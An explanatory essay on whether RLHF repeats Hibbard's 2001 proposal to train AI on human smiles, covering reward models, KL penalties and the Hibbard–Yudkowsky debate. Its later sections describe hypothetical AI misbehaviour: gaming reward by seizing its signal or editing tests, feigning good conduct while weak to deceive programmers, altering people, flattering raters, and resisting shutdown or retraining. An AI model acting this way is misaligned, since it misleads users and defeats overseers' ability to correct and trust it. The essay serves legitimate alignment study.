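# Does training AI on human feedback repeat the proposal to train it on human smiles?

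## The smiles proposal and how models are trained on human feedback today

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make machines that are much more intelligent than people safe to live with. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the periodical Computer Graphics, suggested that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into far more capable ones as their basic values, so that the capable machines would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". Hibbard called the resulting attitude love.

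Hibbard arrived at this idea by way of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He argued that laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Learning needs values to reinforce behaviour, so he preferred to choose those values. He saw some of the danger in this, since a machine that valued only a single number, such as average human happiness, might learn to kill unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children, and he wanted machines to consider people's predicted future happiness, health and wealth as well as their current mood.

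Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that Hibbard's machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any recogniser worth building would distinguish these from people. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky maintained his objection, arguing that labelled examples do not determine how a machine will classify things unlike any of them.

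Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now learn in part from human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. In outline this is Hibbard's design, in which a learned recogniser of a human reaction supplies the training signal for a more capable system. Whether RLHF also repeats the mistake that Yudkowsky saw in the smiles proposal, or avoids it through the large number of comparisons and the repeated corrections, depends largely on the details of the procedure.

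### Learning from labels and learning from reward

The first half of Hibbard's design is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. To teach a program to recognise smiles, engineers collect photographs and label each one "smile" or "not a smile"; the second group might include frowns, cats, boats and cars. The program uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to guess the label of each photograph. When a guess doesn't match the label, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many passes the guesses match the labels, and the engineers test the program on photographs they had held back. Nobody gives the program a definition of a smile, so it classifies photographs using whatever parameters happened to fit the labels.

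The second half of Hibbard's proposal is reinforcement learning, which needs no labelled answers. A system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that bring more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, it gradually learns, roughly, to heat the room when it is cold and leave the heater off when it is warm, because this brings more reward.

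Lambert recounts in *The Nature of Preferences* that the word "reward" comes from psychologists' work on how animals learn. The word "reinforced" in Hibbard's sentence comes from the same work. In machine learning, "reward" means only the number that training increases, whether or not the system enjoys anything.

A designer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for a good conversation. Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. There is no correct answer to which poem is better, as there is to who the current American president is, but most readers will have a favourite. RLHF uses such choices as a proxy, something measurable that engineers reward in place of what they want.

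### The procedure, step by step

RLHF starts from a language model that engineers have already trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. Lambert gave one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

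Getting from the first behaviour to the second usually begins with demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes in how it collected data. For InstructGPT, it hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts, the requests a user types. The model learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

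The contractors then acted as raters, people whose judgments of answers are used in training. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked several outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, each a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. A large part of the method's appeal is that judging answers is much easier than writing them. Lambert remarks in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Raters also don't choose entirely by taste, since OpenAI's contractors worked from pages of guidance on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless.

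Raters for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, marked their choice between two responses on an eight-point scale that ran from A being far better to B being far better, with no option for a tie. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone reduces such ratings to a winner and a loser before training, which discards how much better the winner was.

The comparisons serve to fit a reward model. This is normally a copy of the language model that engineers have altered so that, given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a single number, r, in place of the next token. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 ties these numbers to the raters' choices:

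P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. With equal rewards the prediction would be 50%, and with a difference of 3 it would be about 95%. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%, because only the difference counts, so a reward of 1.2 by itself doesn't measure how helpful an answer is.

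Fitting the reward model is supervised learning, with the raters' choices as the labels. For each comparison, training computes a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss. If the rater picked A in the example, the loss is 0.31 and the adjustment is small. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment, which brings the two rewards closer together, is about 2.7 times as strong. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of answer that raters tend to pick.

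Bradley and Terry's formula assumes that every answer has some underlying strength and that raters' choices are noisy measurements of it. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, but he also describes where it fails. Raters' preferences drift while they work and depend on how the interface frames the choice. For complicated material, their preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. One number also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. Hibbard had warned against giving a machine one number to maximise, though he meant an average over people.

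### Training for reward, with a penalty for drift

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning begins. The language model generates answers to a prompt, the reward model gives one score for each whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage, so the raters influenced it only through the reward model's predictions of their preferences.

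If nothing restrained this process, the language model could drift a long way from where it started. Lambert lists what that looks like at its worst: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, or mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a wildly wrong answer. The general name is over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that what it stood for gets worse. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity that training increases becomes:

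average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To estimate it, engineers generate answers with the new model and find the logarithm of the probability that each model assigns to each answer. They subtract the starting model's figure from the new model's and average the differences. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. The engineers choose β, which sets the penalty for each unit of drift.

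Lambert derives the formula's exact best solution, which shows the effect of β, a setting raters have no say in. The ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take the two answers from before, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose that the starting model gave each of them half the time. With β at 1, the ideal trained model gives A 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters would be expected to choose it. With β at 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives B only about once in 22,000 answers, although raters would still be expected to choose B more than a quarter of the time.

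Developers can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons between answers from the improved model, fitting a new reward model and training against that. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, but say that most of their comparisons were between answers from models trained on demonstrations alone, with only some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. So in the recipe that others copied, rather little of the feedback was on behaviour that reward training had produced. Meta later documented five rounds for Llama 2. According to Lambert, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, though a round need not include new human comparisons.

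Direct preference optimisation, a common variant introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, with the same objective.

The method worked well by the raters' own standard. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%, which is some evidence that the training did more than win raters' approval. Raters who had contributed nothing to the training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the stated preferences of a particular group,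 mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values.

### What else shapes a model in 2026

Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgment from a strong AI model. Much of the judging has therefore moved from people to AI models.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the earliest large-scale use of AI feedback that a company documented. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, such as that an answer should be truthful and should not encourage violence. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles from the list, and engineers train it on the rewritten versions. Then a model reads two answers alongside a principle and picks the better one. Those choices replace the raters' comparisons, and the rest of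 RLHF proceeds as usual. Human judgment still affects the result through the wording of the principles and any human feedback used to train the model that compares answers.

More recently, developers have given AI judges a rubric, a checklist written for the specific prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Its looser principles, such as clear organisation and language that stimulates curiosity, come close to measuring whether a reader would like the answer.

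Other rewards don't depend on opinion. A program can check whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result is the reward. Lambert's group at the Allen Institute named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its reasoning model R1.

Users also supply judgments. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs up or down rates a single answer, so it does not fit the comparison formula, but researchers have developed methods that train on such ratings. Having these buttons does not mean that a company trains on the clicks. Industrial RLHF is closed to outside inspection, as Lambert points out, so outsiders cannot check how the data a laboratory collects relates to the behaviour of the model it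 releases.

The change in the mix shows in three recipes whose developers published them:

| Model | Examples to imitate | Preferences | Checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | human answers to about 13,000 prompts | rankings on about 33,000 prompts; reward training on 31,000 | none |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | about 1 million, mostly machine-made | about 1 million pairs | about 10,000 prompts |
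| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | over 100,000 reasoning samples, later a mix drawn from about 800,000 more | reward models for general preferences, in the final stage | the main stage, and part of the final one |

DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time on R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours it used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning has grown quickly since then, with checkable rewards as the main area of innovation. The developers of several open models of 2026 also train separate specialist models, then train one final model to reproduce what all of them do. Kimi K3 has nine specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each have more than ten. If only some of those specialists learned from raters, human approval affects the public model indirectly and is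 one of many influences on it.

### How large a part human approval still plays

Nobody outside the laboratories can say exactly how much of the feedback used in training comes from humans and how much from AI models, because the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Lambert knows of no study that measures the balance across a broad range of tasks. The partial reports available differ. Nvidia has combined human comparisons bought from the data company Scale AI with judgments from AI models. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described the training of Claude's character as using no human data. In her account, the model writes answers and ranks them itself by how well they match traits that people have described.

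Some early experiments found that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, at least when researchers tested only on chat. Later work that included reasoning tasks got the best results by sending hard cases to people and the rest to AI. Lambert concludes that cheaper substitutes have clearly not displaced human data, and that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. This is a well-placed practitioner's judgment rather than a measurement, but companies do still pay for the data. His lecture describes a typical contract of around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away.

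RLHF was the centre of the training recipe in 2022 and is one component of it in 2026. Its share of the computing may be a poor measure of its influence, because different training signals have different effects. According to Lambert, checkable rewards raise performance where a program can verify the result, while training on preferences shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify. He gives the example of a user who writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that the panic is a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through and then rest. No test suite can show which reply is better, so the reward has to come from a person's approval or a model's estimate of it.

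## What was objected between 2001 and 2012, and which objections carry over

Readers raised three objections to Hibbard's proposal. The wrong-category objection is that the machine's learned idea of a smile will fit every example it has seen but differ from ours in new cases, so it will make things nobody would call a smile. The seized-signal objection is that even a machine with the right idea of a smile will produce smiles with no happiness behind them. The altered-people objection is that the machine will change or mislead people so that they smile more easily, even though those smiles are genuine.

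Yudkowsky made the first two arguments. The third came from a participant in a 2006 mailing-list debate, and Hibbard accepted a version of it in 2012. People often treat all three as one argument, illustrated by a galaxy full of smiley faces, which makes it hard to say whether a flattering chatbot confirms Yudkowsky's warning.

### Hibbard's designs of 2001 and 2004

Hibbard's 2001 column named no learning algorithm, but it was specific about the machine's power. He expected it to run in the servers behind every networked object and to talk with billions of people at once. He thought people would understand its mind about as well as pets understand ours. He thought it dangerous to make such a machine want human company, because some people want to be left alone. He suggested rewarding it when people wanted its company, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. The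 column does not discuss a machine that attracts people by making them dependent on it.

Hibbard changed the design in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a short paper for a 2004 symposium. He wrote that engineers could use supervised learning to build a fixed recogniser of happiness, but he thought it safer for the recogniser to go on learning because the world would keep changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

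The new design has two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other set learns how to behave in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognises it. As safeguards, Hibbard gave long-term happiness much more weight than immediate pleasure, and unhappiness more weight than happiness. He also kept dead people in the calculation at the lowest possible value, so that the machine could not gain by killing the unhappy.

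This version is closer to RLHF than the 2001 one, because people's judgments train the recogniser directly. It is also circular, since only those the recogniser identifies as people can correct it. If it began to mistake something else for a person, that thing's agreement would count too.

### The exchange of June 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of his two chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One quoted the 2001 column as an example of technical failure and objected that an AI trained on smiles could tile the galaxy with smiley faces. He and Hibbard argued about this for ten days on public mailing lists.

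Hibbard (2006) began *Re: Two draft papers* by objecting that Yudkowsky had illustrated the danger with a failed neural network that Hibbard had never proposed to use, assumed a poor implementation, and ignored the 2004 design. He made the point about implementation most sharply on a web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that Yudkowsky's scenario rests on contradictory assumptions, because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

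In his best answer, on 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between discriminating two things and classifying them. Discriminating only means noticing that they differ. Any computer can do this with two photographs by checking whether the files are identical, and a super-intelligent machine could certainly do it with a smiley and a face. Classifying means sorting things into "counts as a smile" and "does not", and nothing in the photograph determines which group it belongs in. A machine could know every difference between a face and a molecular smiley and still classify both as smiles.

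He supported this by reversing the story of the network that was supposed to detect tanks but detected cloudy weather instead. Suppose the programmers had wanted a weather detector, fed the network the same photographs, and found that it had learned to detect tanks. They would have called it stupid. The network is "stupid" only in the sense that it learned something other than what the programmers had in mind, and a network the size of a planet could make the same mistake.

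In an earlier message Yudkowsky had explained why the machine wouldn't notice the mistake and repair it. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, so a recogniser wired in as the machine's values is not a set of instructions that it reads. Hibbard seemed to him to imagine the machine reading its instructions and seeing what their author must have meant.

This resolves the contradiction as Hibbard first stated it, since knowing what people mean by "smile" is different from being rewarded for it. His reply on 15 June was better. He pointed out that people rely all the time on agreeing with each other about how to classify things, and that almost all of them agree on what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with humans on classifications, would learn to classify as they do. He conceded that some cases will be disputed, but said a molecular smiley is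 not one of them. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion to replace "recognise as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do".

Intelligence was no longer supposed to be enough by itself, and the machine also needed a reward for agreement, to give it a reason to use human categories. Yudkowsky had already attacked that idea three days earlier. He argued that the machine in the 2004 design has to recognise agreement, and that "agreement" is as easy to misinterpret as "happiness". He imagined the machine counting tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. He made this objection to rewarding approval sixteen years before InstructGPT.

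Each man also put the burden of proof on the other. On 6 June Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard had not shown any algorithm that avoided the problem, and that anyone can escape a criticism by appealing to a better algorithm without describing it. The next day Hibbard asked for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must produce unfriendly machines, or at least a test against the strongest version of his own scheme. Neither supplied what the other asked for. Yudkowsky also doubted that reinforcement learning could produce intelligence at all, and Hibbard replied that in that case it could not produce a dangerous machine either.

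### Why examples leave the concept open

Yudkowsky built his 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, around the distinction between discriminating and classifying. He opened with the tank story. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it correctly classifies another 100 photographs they had held back. But it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs, because the researchers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days and their forest pictures on sunny ones. Yudkowsky called this a parable that might or might not be fact, and said he had never found an original source. The story therefore illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often it occurs.

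Success on the held-back photographs was falsely reassuring because they came from the same shoot as the training photographs. Success on one kind of example does not statistically guarantee success on another.

Yudkowsky then set out two collections of data. The machine trains on the first:

- smiles: three examples
- not smiles: four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car

After becoming super-intelligent, the machine encounters the second set: two frowns, two cats, one smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories (molecular-scale factories) and two molecular smiley faces. Hibbard would want it to pick out only the smile. Picking out the smile and both molecular smileys would fit its training equally well, because none of its training examples covered molecular smileys. In Yudkowsky's words, the choice between these two classifications "is a property of how the AI performs induction".

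He used a counting argument to show how wide the choice is. An image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is any way of dividing all those images into "yes" and "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

The earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* has a smaller example, in which a day is described by its sky, temperature, humidity and wind, with 24 possible combinations. Any set of those days is a concept, such as "good days for a walk", so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, concepts. If ten of the days are labeled, each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, which leaves 2^14, or 16,384. Exactly half of these include any given unlabeled day, so the labels alone give no guidance about that day. Singling out one concept from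 labels alone would require labeling all 24 days, and for the images it would take 2^65,536 labels.

Every system that learns from fewer examples must therefore favour some concepts over others before it sees any data, a preference called inductive bias. Yudkowsky concluded that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". Hibbard accepted the need for it, writing in a 2004 paper that evolution gave human brains prior biases that make their learning efficient, and that designers would have to give artificial brains similar ones.

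The counting argument shows that examples alone can't pick out the intended concept. It doesn't show that a machine will end up with the molecular smileys, because that depends on which concepts the machine tends to learn, and the argument gives an absurd patchwork of images the same weight as the ordinary idea of a smile. Critics have since replied that real networks are far from equally likely to learn the two.

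The rest of the essay gives reasons to expect a mismatch even in a well-made learner. Yudkowsky argued that people draw the boundaries of a concept like "smile" according to what they want from it. Hibbard sees at once that a molecular smiley isn't a smile because he knows he doesn't want his machine making them. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. The machine can learn about the purposes behind these judgments only from the labels on cases the person has thought to include.

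Sometimes nobody could have included the relevant case in the training data. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a dispute over ending her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether ending her life support was murder, however many it saw. No ancient Greek was ever in her position, so the considerations that make her case hard would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures.

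Yudkowsky used the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the mistake of expecting a simple word to convey to a machine everything its user wants. Hibbard's appeal to consensus answers part of this objection. Where people already agree, as they do about smileys, a machine with access to their agreement can learn from it. Consensus is less helpful in cases like Schiavo's, where people disagreed, and in cases no one has yet imagined.

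Hibbard's observation that a network can learn to tell smileys from faces has the same limit, because it holds only once an engineer thinks to include smileys in the examples. Yudkowsky claimed that people will never think of most of the cases in advance, and that nobody has a reason to label a molecular smiley while machines are too weak to make one.

### Getting the smile without the happiness

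Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky dropped the assumption that the machine misunderstands, and supposed that it learns exactly which human facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it has its own advanced technology, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing".

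Hibbard wanted happiness but rewarded an outward sign of it. Among people, smiles accompany happiness often enough to serve as a proxy, but a machine with enough power can produce smiles without happiness. Better examples would not fix this, because the machine's concept of a smile is already correct.

Yudkowsky applied the same thought to the 2004 design, in which human agreement rewards the recogniser. Even if that worked, he wrote, the machine would mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. The example mixes the two objections. The machine has the wrong concept of agreement if it makes crude imitations of programmers, but it has taken control of the signal if it makes real expressions of agreement that no longer depend on anyone's judgment.

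Continuous learning was meant to catch such errors, but Yudkowsky thought the correction would come too late. In his message of 6 June he wrote that a young machine can't tile the galaxy with smileys, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that this is wrong. Once it can, "your frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces". This assumes that human frowns and manufactured smiles are counted together, and that the machine is strong enough to prevent anyone from switching it off or retraining it. These assumptions fit Hibbard's machine, which learns by itself in the world, but they fit a model in a laboratory less well, because its developers decide which judgments enter training.

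One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay questioned the idea that the machine would behave well while weak because it wanted its programmers' smiles. It could earn only a trivial number of smiles that way compared with the number it could manufacture later. Once it could see this, it would behave well mainly to trick the programmers into trusting it. On this account, a machine would begin to mislead people well before it had the power to do without them.

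### Changing the people

The objection that Hibbard eventually accepted appeared in the 2006 debate, though Yudkowsky did not raise it. On 7 June Hibbard had listed six features of a stronger scheme. The machine would recognise emotions as well as any human and keep relearning how. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness without favouring a larger or smaller population in itself, and give unhappiness extra weight. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

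Robin Lee Powell, another participant, answered that the scheme fails at once, because the machine could find the pleasure centres in human brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He said people recognise such satisfaction in those who are active, have love and meaningful work, and hold curious conversations, but would not recognise it in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently stimulated, and that the machine would recognise it as they do. He asked Powell why it would do something to people that Powell himself could see they wouldn't want. Powell wrote back: "Because *I* care about what people say they want." He said the machine would care only about what makes them happy.

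Hibbard's defence relies on people as they are now. But in the same message he said that expressions of happiness may change as humans evolve, so the machine should keep relearning them from humans. If the machine itself had changed people, it would relearn from the changed people. If it had made them easy to satisfy, they would sincerely confirm that they were satisfied, and the relearning that Hibbard added to keep the recogniser accurate would hide the damage.

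Two years later, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point while complaining that the smiley faces were an implausible example. The commenter wrote that a better one would be a machine that spikes the water supply with a drug that makes everyone profoundly content.

In September 2012 Hibbard conceded an error in a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011. He still rejected the claim about tiling the galaxy with smiling faces, and said that admitting the true error made that claim moot.

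That was partly right. If a proposal fails for one reason, its author doesn't have to keep arguing about another. But the argument about categories applies to any machine that learns what people value from examples, including the one Hibbard proposed next. His 2015 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the problem of modified humans "corrupting the reward generator" and proposes to avoid it by having the machine evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If the judges are people as they were before the machine acted, the machine gains nothing by changing them afterwards. It would still have to learn those people's values statistically from data, so Yudkowsky's question about how it extends them to new cases remains open.

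### The two designs beside RLHF

The comparison uses RLHF in the form that OpenAI applied to InstructGPT, because developers have since added so many other training signals.

| | Hibbard's 2001 design | Hibbard's 2004 design | RLHF (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language | long-term happiness, and people's agreement that the machine has recognised it | raters' rankings of answers |
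| Recogniser | simple machines that learn from human expressions | processes that learn from the agreement of those the machine counts as human | a reward model fitted to comparisons |
| What learns from the reward | a far more intelligent machine | the recogniser and the machine's outward behaviour, side by side | a language model, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point |
| Updating | none; engineers wire the recogniser in | continuous | none while the language model trains; developers can then collect new comparisons |
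| Starting point | not specified | no algorithm specified, but with prior biases taken from fields such as vision and language research | a model pretrained on an enormous quantity of text, then on human demonstrations |
| Power to act on the world | a super-intelligence in contact with everyone | an artificial brain much more intelligent than people | writes text for raters and users to read |

Like both designs, RLHF gets its reward from a learned recogniser of human reactions. Each of the three objections applies to a different part of this shared core, and the other differences in the table strengthen or weaken the objections.

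The wrong-category objection depends partly on where training starts. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine has no information about smiles beyond eleven labelled items. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, including writing about honesty, kindness and good advice. Much of Hibbard's consensus about classifications is in that text. Pretraining therefore supplies the kind of inductive bias that the counting argument leaves out. It may not be the right bias, because a model can contain several concepts that fit the raters' choices, such as "true" and "sounds true".

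The penalty for drift matters here too, because it keeps the language model's answers close to the sort it gave before, which the raters' comparisons are more likely to have covered. It does not improve the reward model's concept. The designs of 2001 and 2004 have no such penalty, and Hibbard expected his machine to transform society. RLHF with a weak penalty loses some of this protection.

Hibbard encountered both sides of the trade-off in the row on updating. A fixed recogniser can't learn from people the machine has altered, but the machine can keep exploiting its mistakes. Further training can correct those mistakes, but the recogniser would then be learning from people the machine may have influenced.

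RLHF can involve both optimizing a fixed reward model and collecting new human judgments. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the model had nobody to flatter or mislead and could only pursue what the reward model had already learned. When developers collect fresh comparisons, raters judge answers from a model that has been trained for approval. If it has become better at making wrong answers look right, some of those answers will win, and the next reward model will score them higher. The fresh comparisons can also expose a mistake in the old reward model. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger.

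An AI's power to act matters mainly for the objection that it would seize the signal it is trained on. A model that only writes text for a separate program to score can affect its score only through what it writes. Developers now also let language models run programs and use websites, which gives them more ways to affect how people or programs judge them. These models still have far less power than Yudkowsky's machine, which had its own molecular factories.

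### Where flattery belongs, and what would test the other objections

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, resembles the failure described in *Magical Categories* because developers wanted good answers and got pleasing ones, but it comes from the labels themselves. If someone asks for comments on a business plan that contains a serious error, and raters prefer an answer that praises the plan to one that points out the error, the reward model learns to score praise higher. That correctly predicts what raters would choose. In the tank story, by contrast, the network learned the wrong lesson from correct labels.

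The model hasn't seized the signal either, because a person read the answer and really did prefer it. But the answer swayed that person's judgment, by appealing to vanity or hiding the error, so this failure belongs with the altered-people objection. Misled raters are the clearer case, because a rater who can't check a long calculation may sincerely approve a confident wrong one.

Flattery is much milder than the machine that modifies humans in Hibbard's 2012 note, because a flattering answer mostly relies on weaknesses that people already have. It also requires no plan by the model, since training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why raters liked them. But in both cases, the reward rises because of an effect on the judge, while what the judge was supposed to evaluate gets no better.

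The remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. If the reward model has learned the wrong category, more comparisons could help it learn the raters' preferences more accurately. But if the raters themselves prefer flattery, a more accurate reward model would reward flattery more reliably. The remedy then has to come from elsewhere, such as raters with more time or expertise, guidance that tells raters to reward corrections, or a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

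Some flattery may still come from a category error. Because polite agreement often wins, a reward model could learn to score it highly even in cases where raters would have chosen the correction. Researchers can test whether flattery comes from this error or from the raters' own reactions by showing the same pairs of answers to new raters. If the new raters also prefer the flattering answer, the reward model predicted them correctly and the fault lies in their reaction. If they prefer the correction, the reward model learned the wrong concept of what raters like.

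The same comparison is the main test of the wrong-category objection in general, because it checks whether people also prefer the answers that the reward model scores highly. The result depends heavily on which answers are tested. InstructGPT's success with raters from outside its training data is good evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of particular individuals. But those raters were judging ordinary requests, so the test was more like the one on the 100 held-back photographs than the Pentagon's own. Harder tests would use prompts unlike any in training, or answers that the language model reached after long training against one reward model with a weak penalty. Unrestrained training can produce gibberish that the reward model scores highly but no rater would choose, which is a small, real example of the failure. If a reward model still matched people's judgments in these harder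 tests, that would count against Yudkowsky's prediction.

Evidence on whether a system would seize its reward signal is harder to find, because Yudkowsky expected the machine to behave well while it was weak. Years of good conduct by systems that can't reach their own reward are almost no evidence either way. A useful experiment would give a system such access on a small scale, for example by letting it edit the file that stores its score or press its own thumbs-up button. Researchers would then measure whether it does so, whether further training makes it do so more often, and whether it continues after being penalised. Results from systems trained on program-checked rewards, such as a model that changes the tests its code must pass, would also bear on the objection. They would show a system obtaining the signal without doing the work, but they would be weaker evidence about human approval.

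## Arguments over whether a trained network learns the intended concept

Critics of *Magical Categories* reply to the molecular smiley example that a network trained on enough human material learns roughly the concepts people use, so nobody needs to label the odd cases in advance. Researchers and forum writers have argued over this reply since about 2022, often meaning different things by it. It can mean that a machine will know what people value, or that it will act on that knowledge.

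### What the counting argument leaves out

Yudkowsky's counting argument can't describe how real networks learn. A network that chose at random among the concepts that fit its labels would do no better than a coin toss on new photographs. Yet the network in his tank story got 100 held-back photographs right, and the chance of doing that by tossing coins is about 1 in 10^30. Real networks also routinely do well on held-back examples, so they must strongly favour some concepts over others.

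Yudkowsky himself had called supervised learning almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. The open question is which concepts networks tend to learn. In 2024 a commenter under the essay argued that he had been too pessimistic about this, and that the counting argument was therefore wrong or at least irrelevant. The commenter's main example was chess, because Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of building a chess program by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Language models trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a neural network.

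Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that the strongest game-playing programs also search ahead through possible moves. Search helps, but a network can play well without it. A network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, picked moves without searching and won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program of good amateur strength that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Networks learn far more from examples than Yudkowsky expected in 2008. But chess and Go are favourable cases, because the rules settle who has won, so every label is correct and anyone can check it. Nobody has to decide whether a vague human word applies to something no labeller has seen. A network's strong bias toward certain concepts may also favour the wrong concept. What the tank network learned was far from random, but it learned to detect the weather.

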